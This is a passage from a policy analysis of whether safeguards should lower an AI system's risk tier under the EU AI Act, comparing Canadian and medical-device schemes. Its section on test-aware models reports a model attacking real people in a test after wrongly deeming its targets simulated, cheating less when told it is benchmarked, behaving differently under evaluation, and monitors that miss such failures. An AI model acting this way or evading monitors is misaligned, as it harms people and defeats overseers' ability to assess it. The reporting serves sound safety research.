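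Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had wrongly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor did not flag the error. A recruiter who relies on a hiring tool's summary of a CV could miss the tool's mistakes in the same way.

### Removal from downloadable models

Users can strip the safeguards from downloadable models, and modified copies that no longer refuse requests are easy to find online. For such models, how often the original version refuses harmful requests is a poor guide to real use.

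Removing dangerous text from training data is more promising, because a user cannot extract knowledge that the model never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a request.

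UK AISI reached a more cautious conclusion in October 2026 about downloadable protein models, which are specialised AI tools for biology. It found that data filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of model.

Studies like these measure how much work it takes to undo a safeguard, but they cannot establish how many people will do that work or how many will download a copy of the model that someone else has already modified.

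### Loss after an update

A safeguard that passed its tests can weaken when the provider changes the model for another reason. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it so agreeable that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people. The standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the model.

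Customers can cause a similar loss when they adapt a model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024), Qi and colleagues retrained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on an ordinary set of instructions and answers that was not designed to be harmful. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to about 16%. The model is now old, and the size of the effect will differ for others, but the study shows that a customer can damage a safeguard without meaning to.

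A measured failure rate applies only to the version of a system that was tested, so a provider that updates its product every few weeks would have to repeat the test each time. Repeating the old test may not be enough, since OpenAI's update caused a problem the company had no test for.

Updates can also make a system safer. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies outside a simulation.

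### Human reviewers who defer to the machine

For the hiring tool, the most important evidence concerns the recruiter's sign-off. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job applicants of similar quality for 16 occupations, some alone and others with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

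If a recruiter corrected only one in ten of the errors that the bias check had missed, the 20 remaining harms a year in the earlier worked example would fall to 18. A recruiter who corrected 99% would reduce them to 0.2. The experiment did not measure corrections in this way, and its participants were not professional recruiters filling their own vacancies. Even so, it gives a provider little reason to assume that recruiters who sign off on recommendations will catch most of the biased ones.

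Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80% of assessments when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

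Human review is still worth keeping despite this kind of deference. In the MASAI trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden, Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers without a significant increase in false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

The trial measured how well radiologists and AI performed together in routine screening, which is closer to real use than a laboratory experiment. It did not measure how often the radiologists corrected the AI. People and AI can perform well together because the AI is usually right, even if the people are poor at noticing when it is wrong.

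People also make mistakes on easy tasks. In the benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, individual human testers answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, while the best models scored higher on the whole set. A second AI system might therefore catch more errors than a human reviewer in some cases, provided that the two systems do not tend to make the same mistakes.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Awareness may have some effect. Wilson and colleagues found that participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. This improvement was small compared with the influence of the AI's recommendations.

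A provider can test this safeguard directly by inserting cases with known errors into the recruiter's normal work and counting how many the recruiter corrects. The result would apply to that employer's staff and workload and could be quite different elsewhere.

### Models that suspect they are in a test

All the test results so far apply to real use only if a system behaves the same way there as it does in a test. An output filter that checks only text or images should do so, because it classifies the same material the same way each time. Refusal training and other safeguards inside a model are less predictable, because advanced models often detect that they are being tested.

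In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for the same model, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored high for treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. According to the post, Anthropic hardly estimates whether this effect made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

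The available experiments have produced conflicting results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the researcher added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used a single task and a single added line, and the author calls the work very tentative. If the effect is general, tests will underestimate how often such models misbehave.

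Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse at OpenAI. They compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the test measured improved its results substantially, while naming the wrong objective made them substantially worse.

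The two studies measured different behaviour in different models, so they do not contradict each other. Together they mean that a provider cannot correct its test results by adding a standard margin for suspicion, because it does not know the direction of the error in advance. Hsu and Arnesen's approach of comparing tests with matched cases from real use provides better evidence, but a provider can apply it only after releasing the system or at least starting to use it internally.

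A provider might also dismiss a bad test result by arguing that the model knew the test wasn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. They studied an incident in July 2026 in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test at the UK institute. In simulated versions of the incident, the model frequently gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for models from other companies.

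No single test is conclusive, so developers combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring can reveal failures that the tests missed, and the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems after sale.

That source of evidence may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses the UK institute's pre-release tests of advanced models to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. It finds that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A provider whose monitors report fewer incidents each year would then have to show that the decline came from a safer system and not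 from monitors missing more.

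## Should safeguards lower the tier? The arguments premise by premise

As the law stands, a safeguard that makes a listed use safer almost never changes a system's tier. Whether the law ought to reward such a safeguard with a lower tier is a question of policy. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. A system's duties should follow the risk it actually poses.
2. Safeguards can greatly reduce that risk.
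3. Someone can verify the reduction before the system goes on sale.
4. The reduction will last without the high-risk duties.
5. Wrongly lowering a tier does less damage than needlessly burdening a safe system.

Business groups relied on several of these premises in their replies to the Commission's 2026 consultation on its draft classification guidelines. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK, 2026) wants a "more proportionate framework" for systems that only support human decisions or whose output a person reviews. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, asks the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) to take account of contractual limits on use and, for some infrastructure systems, of backups and human intervention. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), however, objects to examples in the draft that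 suggest human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk tier, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

Some of these requests are about interpreting the law, while others would change it. The Commission also used the consultation to collect ideas for its yearly review of the high-risk list. Its guidelines can only interpret Article 6, so they could not introduce a general rule that human review lowers a system's risk tier. That would require a new law or, for Annex III systems that do not profile people, a new exemption condition under Article 6(6).

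### Should duties follow actual risk?

Recital 26 of the Act supports the first premise, because it calls for rules that fit "the intensity and scope of the risks" from AI systems. The EU treaties also require EU law to go no further than its objectives require. In the earlier worked example, a hiring tool without a bias check unfairly rejects 2,000 applicants a year, and one with a check that catches 99% of those cases unfairly rejects 20, yet both providers have the same duties.

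Some legal scholars conclude that the Act is not truly risk-based. They object that it puts whole categories of use in the high-risk tier without assessing individual systems, and that the legislature chose the categories by political compromise, with little evidence of harm. Simple rule-based software can be subject to the same duties as a machine-learning system whose behaviour is much harder to predict. The scholars also think the Act gives too little weight to the benefits of AI.

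Much of this criticism is fair, but only part of it supports giving credit for safeguards. If the legislature listed the wrong uses, the remedy is to correct the list. The scholars mostly propose changes of this kind: better evidence for the list, new exemption conditions, and duties that adapt to the system within the tier. The business groups concentrate on moving systems down a tier, but a rule that duties follow actual risk would also move some up. For example, a companion chatbot that handled suicidal users badly might have to be classified as high-risk, although companionship is not a listed use.

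The main objection to the premise is the loss of legal certainty. If the tier depends on intended purpose, a provider and its customers can work it out before the provider has written any code. BSA itself welcomes the draft's confirmation that the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, because this gives companies a "predictable baseline". If the tier depended on residual risk, providers would need test results to determine it, and an update could change it.

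Supporters can answer that the present rules are not very certain either. DIHK complains that "material influence", the test behind the Article 6(3) exemption, remains vague. Credit for safeguards could also be optional, so that a provider that preferred certainty could accept the high-risk duties instead. That would protect providers, but an employer that bought the tool would still have to find out which deployer duties applied and check again whenever the tool's tier changed.

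### How much safeguards reduce risk

The second premise is easiest to defend for physical dangers. For AI that analyses pressure data in a municipal water system, BSA argues that the Commission should ask whether a backup, redundant controls or human intervention could prevent damage, and whether the AI only gives advice. DIHK likewise wants the Commission to consider fallback mechanisms and independent safety layers before it treats AI in critical infrastructure as a safety component. An engineer can test an independent shut-off valve by simulating an AI failure, and the valve works the same way however convincing the AI's output looks.

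That is not true of human reviewers, on whom the business groups rely heavily. According to CADE, CDT Europe wants the guidelines to emphasize automation bias more. The hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues supports that concern.

BSA would exempt a system that classifies whether applicants have the necessary experience, provided that a recruiter sets the criteria and reviews the result. But the system would still interpret each CV, and it might fail to recognise experience gained abroad or under an unusual job title. A recruiter who looked only at the applicants marked as qualified would not notice the error.

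DIHK is less favourable to such tools than its general position suggests, since it names CV screening and candidate ranking among the uses that may warrant high-risk classification. But elsewhere in the same reply it suggests focusing the high-risk tier on fully automated employment decisions, which would seem to exclude a ranking tool whose results a recruiter signs off on.

### Can a low probability offset a serious interference with rights?

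Even a large reduction in the probability of harm may not justify a lower tier if the interference with people's rights is severe. One example is police use of live facial recognition in public places, which the Act bans with a few exceptions, such as preventing an imminent terrorist attack. In *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), a reply to an earlier consultation, the digital-rights group Access Now argues that the permitted uses must remain high-risk because they still severely limit the rights of everyone in the area. It wants the police to obtain authorisation, limit the area they cover, and use only temporary and clearly marked equipment. Access Now treats these safeguards as conditions for using the system at all, not as reasons to reduce the duties that apply to it.

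The interference here is certain, because the system scans every passer-by. A more accurate system would misidentify fewer people, but it would scan just as many.

Some of the scholars who call the Act insufficiently risk-based also doubt that risk is a suitable measure for fundamental rights at all. They argue that an action either violates a right or does not, and that an average across society can hide a grave wrong to one person. The argument is a serious one, but taken strictly it would count against having any risk tiers for rights, so it does not support a lower tier for safe systems.

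The hiring tool differs from facial recognition because discrimination is an error in its use, not part of its purpose. A working bias check spares 1,980 applicants a year an unfair rejection, and that should count when deciding where authorities spend their effort. The 20 applicants who are still unfairly rejected suffer the same wrong as before, and a lower tier should not weaken their claims under discrimination law. Giving credit for a lower probability of harm is therefore defensible when the harm comes from errors, but much harder to defend when the intended use itself interferes with rights.

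### Verification before sale

Some safeguards can be tested before a product goes on the market. Article 9 already requires such tests for high-risk systems, and the new bans on sexual imagery make an image generator's legality depend on safeguards that demonstrably work. Supporters of lowering the tier can argue that if an authority can judge a filter when deciding whether to ban a product, it could also judge a bias check when deciding whether to reduce a provider's duties.

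Published tests often predict real use poorly because attackers adapt and providers update their products. Some safeguards also belong to the customer. BSA points out that a provider may have no "visibility into backup plans used by deployers", particularly if it sells a standard product. BSA says this to ask for clearer guidance on infrastructure, but it also weakens BSA's request to count backups, because a provider can't prove before sale that a backup works if it can't see it.

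A scheme could avoid this by counting only safeguards that the provider builds in and controls. The bias check would then count, but the recruiter's review mostly would not, because its quality depends on the employer.

Another question is who does the verifying. Providers now classify their own systems, and DIHK wants a company that has documented its system openly and in good faith to be able to rely on its own assessment, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. BSA asks for a transition period in which authorities would not treat an honest misuse of the Article 6(3) exemption as circumvention. BSA's request would change little, because the Act already fines misclassification only when the provider intended to avoid the rules. DIHK's proposal may go further, if "rely on" means that an authority could not correct an honest mistake.

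Civil-society groups want less self-assessment. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, calls the Article 6(3) exemption a "huge victory for industry lobbyists". It warns that the high-risk rules become less predictable the more they depend on how providers describe their products.

Credit for safeguards would make self-assessment riskier than it is now. An authority can check a claim that software only sorts files by looking at what the software does, but to check a claim that a bias check catches 99% of errors, it needs test data that only the provider may hold. Leniency towards honest mistakes would not help applicants. If the provider sincerely overestimated a check that caught nothing, 1,980 more people a year would still face unfair rejection.

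An independent assessor would be more credible, but its fee might exceed what the provider would save in a lower tier. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, can carry out its own conformity assessment in the high-risk tier. If providers had to pay an outside body to prove that they deserved a lower tier, only those with large savings at stake would apply.

### The circularity objection

The most serious objection is to the premise that safeguards will last without the high-risk duties. Suppose the hiring company examines its data for bias, adds the 99% check, keeps logs and monitors the tool after sale, all because the Act requires it. An authority then finds that the remaining risk is low and moves the tool to a lower tier. The Act no longer requires the company to examine its data for bias, keep logs or monitor the tool.

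A year later the company replaces the underlying model, and the bias check stops working properly. Nobody has to test for this or report it, because the lower tier removed the duties that kept the risk low. The risk returns to its old level, so the tool belongs in the high-risk tier again. Once the tool is back there, the company repairs the check, the risk falls, and the tool again qualifies for the lower tier.

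The draft guidelines avoid this problem by treating safeguards as a result of the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. That describes the law accurately, but the legislature could have chosen another rule.

One possible reply from supporters is that companies would keep good safeguards anyway, because discrimination law would still apply and customers would not want a tool that exposed them to lawsuits. This is probably true of some providers. But a rejected applicant rarely learns that a score was unfair, and an employer may not notice either unless somebody compares results across many applicants. The high-risk duties ensure, among other things, that such comparisons are made.

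Another reply is to give credit only for protection beyond what the Act requires, so that compliance alone would not move a system out of the high-risk tier. If the law required a check that caught 99% of errors, a company could earn credit with one that caught 99.9%. But Article 9 contains no such figure, so someone would first have to set one for each kind of system. The company could also still let the check get worse once its system was in the lower tier.

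A few safeguards do not easily weaken over time. If a boiler's design prevents the AI from controlling combustion, the protection lasts as long as the design does. The circularity objection is weak in such cases, and the Act already comes closest to giving credit for safeguards of this kind. Filters, bias checks and human review, however, need continuing attention to stay effective.

### A lower tier with conditions

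The most promising reply is to make the lower tier conditional. The hiring company would face the full duties again if it stopped maintaining the bias check, testing it after every update or giving the results to the authority.

The Article 6(3) exemption is a partial precedent, because exempt systems remain under some supervision. Besides documentation and registration, the Commission's draft guidelines describe monitoring obligations for them, as the law firm CMS notes in *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines*. But the exemption depends on the system's task, which changes only if someone changes the product's functions or use. A bias check can fail while the product appears unchanged, so an exemption based on such checks would need stricter conditions.

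A conditional tier does answer the circularity objection as a matter of logic, because the duty to maintain the safeguard no longer disappears. What it saves is less clear. If the hiring tool's lower tier rested on its bias check, most of the high-risk duties would have to continue in some form:

| High-risk duty | What would have to continue |
|---|---|
| Risk management and bias testing (Articles 9 and 10) | Tests of the check, repeated after each update |
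| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Records of the check, its tests and its known weaknesses |
| Logs (Article 12) | Enough data to find errors that the check missed |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Little, unless the credit also relied on the recruiter |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Control over changes that could affect the check |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Some other proof that the check works |
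| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Nearly everything that concerns bias |

The provider could save on documentation unrelated to bias and on parts of its quality management system. The savings would be modest, and the result would look much like the high-risk tier with simpler procedures.

The conditions would also be only as effective as the testing. If the check failed completely, there would be 165 more unfair rejections a month. Up to 495 more applicants could be unfairly rejected before anyone noticed if the provider tested every quarter, and up to 1,980 if it tested once a year.

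Returning a system to the full duties might be difficult as well. A provider that had spent three years in the lower tier might have no record of how it chose its training data in that time. The authority would then have to either take the product off the market over missing paperwork or accept the gap. The provider could prevent this only by keeping the records from the start, which would further reduce the savings. The authority would also need to know which systems were in the conditional tier. EDRi makes a similar argument about the present exemption, saying that without registration, authorities might not know which providers had exempted themselves and whose documents to request.

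### Incentives to improve safety

A fixed tier gives providers no legal reward for doing more than the tier requires. A company that raises its bias check's catch rate from 99% to 99.9% pays for the improvement and keeps the same duties. Industry groups add that the duties take money away from improving products. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, quotes a mid-sized industrial AI company that spends "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" on compliance and sees no real value for its product. One company's complaint is weak evidence, and a firm that sells AI may not count protection for third parties as value. Still, documentation takes up engineering time that could otherwise go into a bias check.

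The duties can also discourage particular safety measures. DIHK warns that the need to revise technical documentation may delay useful updates. BSA argues that companies will have less reason to adopt ordinary security tools, such as threat detection, if the Commission classifies those tools as high-risk. The robot's vision system raises the same difficulty, because a manufacturer can avoid the duties by installing a fence.

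However, a lower tier would reward only improvements that cross its threshold. If the threshold for hiring tools were a 99% catch rate, a provider at 97% would have a strong reason to improve, but one at 60% might not try, and one at 99.1% would gain nothing by going further. Providers would also focus on whatever the test measured, and a larger reward would make risk hacking more tempting.

Gradually lightening duties within the high-risk tier would give providers a steadier incentive. The Act already allows some of this. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a provider with a well-tested bias check could argue for less intensive review by recruiters. The reward is small, but the system stays in the high-risk tier and the provider must still test it.

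A fixed tier still creates some incentives. Article 9's rising standard for acceptable risk puts pressure on the slowest companies, but it gives the leaders little incentive to improve.

### What the high-risk duties cost

The last premise compares two mistakes, and the cost of one of them is disputed. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal for the 2026 amendments, repeats an estimate from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The theoretical maximum cost for a high-risk system is about €10,000 if the company follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In the 2025 document, the Commission also acknowledges that reliable calculations did not yet exist because most of the Act did not yet apply.

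DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) gives far higher costs for a small or medium-sized company, of up to €319,000 at the start and €150,000 in each later year. It also attributes the €319,000 figure to the Commission's 2021 assessment, and it cites another estimate of €600,000 in initial costs.

Much of the gap probably concerns quality management. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an early dispute over whether to count the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can reach hundreds of thousands of euros. Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, included it. Commission staff left it out because they believed that most companies making AI already had such a system. Both can be right about different companies, since a medical-device manufacturer is likely to have one and a start-up that sells hiring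 software may not.

The €600,000 estimate is a poor guide for the hiring company because it includes more than €200,000 for external certification, which providers of hiring tools do not need. The Commission's figure may be too low because it assumes that harmonised standards are in place, and most are still missing. In the Commission's survey of companies that had joined the AI Pact, a voluntary compliance initiative, 20% of respondents expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without those standards, and another 27% expected an increase of 20% to 50%.

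None of these figures is exactly what a lower tier would save, because a provider with excellent safeguards already pays for testing and would keep doing so. The careful companies that most deserve a lower tier would therefore tend to save the least from it.

### Comparing the two mistakes

A simple calculation shows how the two mistakes trade off. Suppose a provider claims that its bias check works, and an authority has to decide whether to lower the tool's tier. On a pure cost comparison, lowering it is worthwhile if

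q < C / (d × H × v)

Here q is the probability that the check fails, C is the yearly cost of the duties the provider would avoid, H is the number of extra unfair rejections a year if the check fails, d is the share of these that the high-risk duties would have prevented, and v is the value of preventing one unfair rejection. For the large hiring tool, H is 1,980, d is assumed to be 0.5 and v is assumed to be €5,000. The table shows the highest q at which a lower tier would still be worthwhile. For C, it uses DIGITALEUROPE's yearly figure and the top of the Commission's range, which is generously treated as a yearly cost.

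| Applications a year | Duties cost €150,000 a year | Duties cost €17,500 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3% | 0.35% |
| 20,000 | Pays at any probability | 35% |

For the large tool, the authority would have to be at least 97% sure that the check works, even on the industry's figures. Few authorities could be that sure of human review or a lightly tested filter. For the small tool, the duties might cost more than their protection is worth, even if the check is doubtful. The value of €5,000 is arbitrary. At €50,000, every threshold in the table would fall to a tenth (the small tool's to 30% on the industry's figures), so the authority would need to be more certain that the check works.

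The number of people affected thus matters more to this comparison than the quality of the safeguard. DIHK asks for an approach that considers both company size and the number of people the company's system affects. EDRi objects to using company size as a measure of risk, because a firm with a few hundred employees can build surveillance tools. EDRi is right about size, since a company with ten employees could process 2 million applications, but its objection does not apply to counting the people affected.

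The calculation leaves out who bears each loss. A provider can pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, and the legislature can later remove a duty that proves useless. An applicant who loses a job because of an unfair score did not choose the tool, may never find out what happened and has little chance of getting the job back. Anyone who thinks this matters will demand more certainty than the table suggests.

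It also leaves out the benefits of systems that never reach the market. DIHK reports that a high-risk label can deter businesses from using AI even where the law allows it, because they fear the compliance work and penalties. If a well-tested hiring tool is delayed and the alternative is a prejudiced recruiter whose decisions nobody checks for bias, applicants may be worse off. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in hiring. The harm of keeping a good system out of use is much easier to see in breast cancer screening, where AI support helped radiologists in the Swedish trial find more cancers. Needless burdens there could do as much harm as a tier that is too low.

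## Regulatory schemes that give credit for safeguards

Canada already counts safeguards when it classifies automated systems in its federal government, and the international standard for medical-device software gives credit for some of them. Other schemes have been proposed or exist in related areas of law. The schemes differ in which safeguards count, how much credit they get and who decides, so the same applicant-ranking tool could be treated quite differently under each.

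### Canada's capped discount

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists AI tools that screen résumés among the systems covered, and a system remains in scope even if an officer makes the final decision.

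The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Under the current rules, the risk answers produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points, and the mitigation answers produce a separate score of up to 77. The impact score, as a percentage of its maximum, places the system in one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

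A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from the raw score. Suppose a department buys the hiring tool and gives it a raw score of 93, or 55% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), the score falls to about 79, or 46.8%, and the tool drops to Level II. With 61 points, the tool would stay at Level III. Earning all 77 points would not increase the deduction.

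The deduction is 15% of the raw score rather than 15 percentage points, so it can lower a system by one level at most. This cap is the scheme's main protection against excessive credit. A Level III system drops only if its raw score is below about 59%, and a Level IV system only if it is below about 88%. A system with a raw score of 90% stays at Level IV however good its safeguards are.

Dropping one level can still remove important requirements. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a person must make the final decision at Level III, staff must complete training courses, and the department's deputy head must approve the system. Level II has none of these requirements. A department can therefore earn credit partly for letting staff override the system, and use that credit to move from Level III to Level II, where a person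 no longer has to make the final decision.

The scheme handles the circularity problem better than a simple drop from the EU's high-risk tier would. Bias testing, outcome monitoring and a way to challenge decisions are compulsory at every level, so a lower level does not remove the duties that keep a safeguard working. The Secretariat also says that carrying out the measures a level requires does not change the level. But a department can change the level by completing a new assessment, and it must complete a second assessment before launch. The scoring rule does not exclude required measures from the mitigation points in that second assessment.

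### A hiring tool close to the boundary

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has put a hiring tool of its own through this process. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* describes how it bought Knockri, a platform that scores recorded job interviews, to pilot in a live recruitment process. The software transcribes each candidate's answers, identifies the work-related behaviours they mention and compares these with a list for the job. The pilot was to include about 350 candidates for administrative and executive posts.

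The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the assessed tool a raw score of 33, a mitigation score of 37 and a final score of 28, which puts it in Level I. The form does not list the maximum scores, but the result fits those in an earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which are 126 for the raw score and 46 for mitigation. A mitigation score of 37 is 80.4% of 46, just enough for the discount that lowers the raw score, but only 48% of the current maximum.

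Using those earlier maximums, the raw score was 26.2% (Level II) and the discounted score was 22.2% (Level I). The discount therefore seems to have lowered the level, and it would not have applied with one fewer mitigation point.

The Secretariat took one of its 37 points for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment. That assessment was apparently unfinished, since the same form lists its estimated completion date as April 2024 and describes its content in the future tense. Without that point, the tool would have been in Level II.

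Some of the risk answers also look generous. The Secretariat answered that the system would not use personal information as input, although the input consists of recordings of candidates talking about their work. Using personal data adds points (Kaye 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*). The Secretariat also rated the effect on people's economic interests as little to none, partly because the number of job openings stays the same whatever the selection method. The total does stay the same, but a candidate with an unfairly low score may lose a job to somebody else.

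Level I does not require advance notice to candidates, staff training, or outside review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes outside review compulsory from Level II upward. The Secretariat planned to go beyond Level I's requirements by having an adviser review every candidate, training hiring managers, and letting candidates choose an in-person assessment instead. These plans would probably have made the pilot safer than the score alone suggests, but Level I did not require the Secretariat to keep the adviser's review or the training.

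A mitigation discount often does not change a system's impact level. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases reduces the score from 54 to 46. Both scores fall in Level II under the earlier maximum of 126. Departments have a strong incentive to find one more mitigation point only when their systems score near a boundary between levels.

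### What the Canadian score measures

The mitigation points reward procedures, whatever their results. On the Knockri form, a documented process for testing data for bias was worth two points. A hiring tool would earn those points whether its bias check caught 99% of unfair rejections or none, as long as the department had documented how it tests. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) similarly objects that designers need only confirm that processes exist and do not have to disclose the design details that could cause harm.

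A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which can also work in its favor. It loses points this way on mitigation questions, but on risk questions its system looks safer. For example, a department that has never investigated how its hiring tool affects older applicants could get a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found a problem.

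In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the assessment of a system that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation. The immigration department rated the system Level II and its effect on rights and freedoms as little to none, reasoning that the system automates only favourable eligibility decisions and leaves refusals to officers.

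The researchers compared this with Reddit discussions in which applicants described waits that disrupted time-sensitive job offers and refusals that kept parents from visiting a pregnant daughter. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and it is impossible to tell from their accounts whether the sorting system caused any of the delays. But the accounts do describe long uncertainty, a kind of harm that the questionnaire barely covers.

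Departments score themselves, and Kaye reports that they do not have to involve the Secretariat's oversight team. One of its officials acknowledged that the quality of assessments varies but thought it had improved over five years.

Publication partly makes up for this. Departments must post their completed forms online, so an outsider can recalculate Knockri's score and see that the privacy assessment was unfinished. The EU database entry for a system exempt under Article 6(3) contains too little detail for a similar check. Even in Canada, the safeguards are harder to check than the arithmetic. Das and colleagues found that many of the documents behind the visa assessment, such as those on bias testing, were not public.

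### Credit only for protection outside the software

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical-device software, is stricter about which safeguards count. It puts software in safety class C if a failure could lead to an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury, in class B if the possible injury is less serious, and in class A if no unacceptable risk remains. The class determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must design, test and document the software. For example, only class C requires a detailed design for every unit of code.

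Under the 2015 amendment, the manufacturer must assume a software failure probability of 1 when classifying the software. The manufacturer may count only risk controls outside the software, which can be hardware, an independent software system or a healthcare procedure. The original 2006 edition accepted only hardware controls, and a hardware control could lower the class by only one step.

Suppose a program controls how fast an infusion pump delivers a drug. A dose-checking routine within the program cannot lower the program's class, because whatever makes the program fail could also disable the routine. A separate mechanical limiter that prevents a dangerous dose can lower the class if the pump cannot fail in another dangerous way, such as by stopping the drug altogether.

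The medical standard deals with physical injury and does not apply to hiring, but a regulator could use the same logic there. In the earlier example, the built-in bias check and a recruiter who catches half of the errors it misses reduce unfair rejections from 2,000 a year to 10. A regulator following the standard's logic would ignore the built-in check, so if the recruiter caught half of all errors, the tool's class would depend on 1,000 unfair rejections a year.

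Even a 50% catch rate may be optimistic, because participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues tended to follow biased recommendations. A recruiter who caught only a tenth of the errors would miss 1,800. Under the medical standard, a procedure that people carry out counts as an external control, but the manufacturer must still show that it is effective.

Independent monitoring software from another company might do better. It could compare scores across groups and hold back a suspicious ranking before the recruiter saw it. If it caught 99% of errors without relying on the tool, 20 would remain. But if both companies built on the same general-purpose model, the monitor might miss the same cases as the tool.

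People would also depend on the monitor, so its failure would be as serious as the harm it was meant to prevent. The medical standard applies the same principle to software that controls a risk. The monitor's developer would therefore take on some of the work that the hiring company saved, much as the duties that come with protecting workers apply to the robot's camera.

This approach makes it hard for a provider to gain credit by overstating how well its own filter works. Manufacturers could still exploit it, however, because they decide what risk is acceptable. It would also give no credit for some good protections, such as data cleaning, because they happen inside the system.

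The safety class is also separate from the device's legal risk class, which under EU law depends mainly on its intended purpose. Adding a limiter to the pump would reduce the development work on its software, but the manufacturer would still need the independent assessment that medical-device law requires.

### Assessing concrete scenarios

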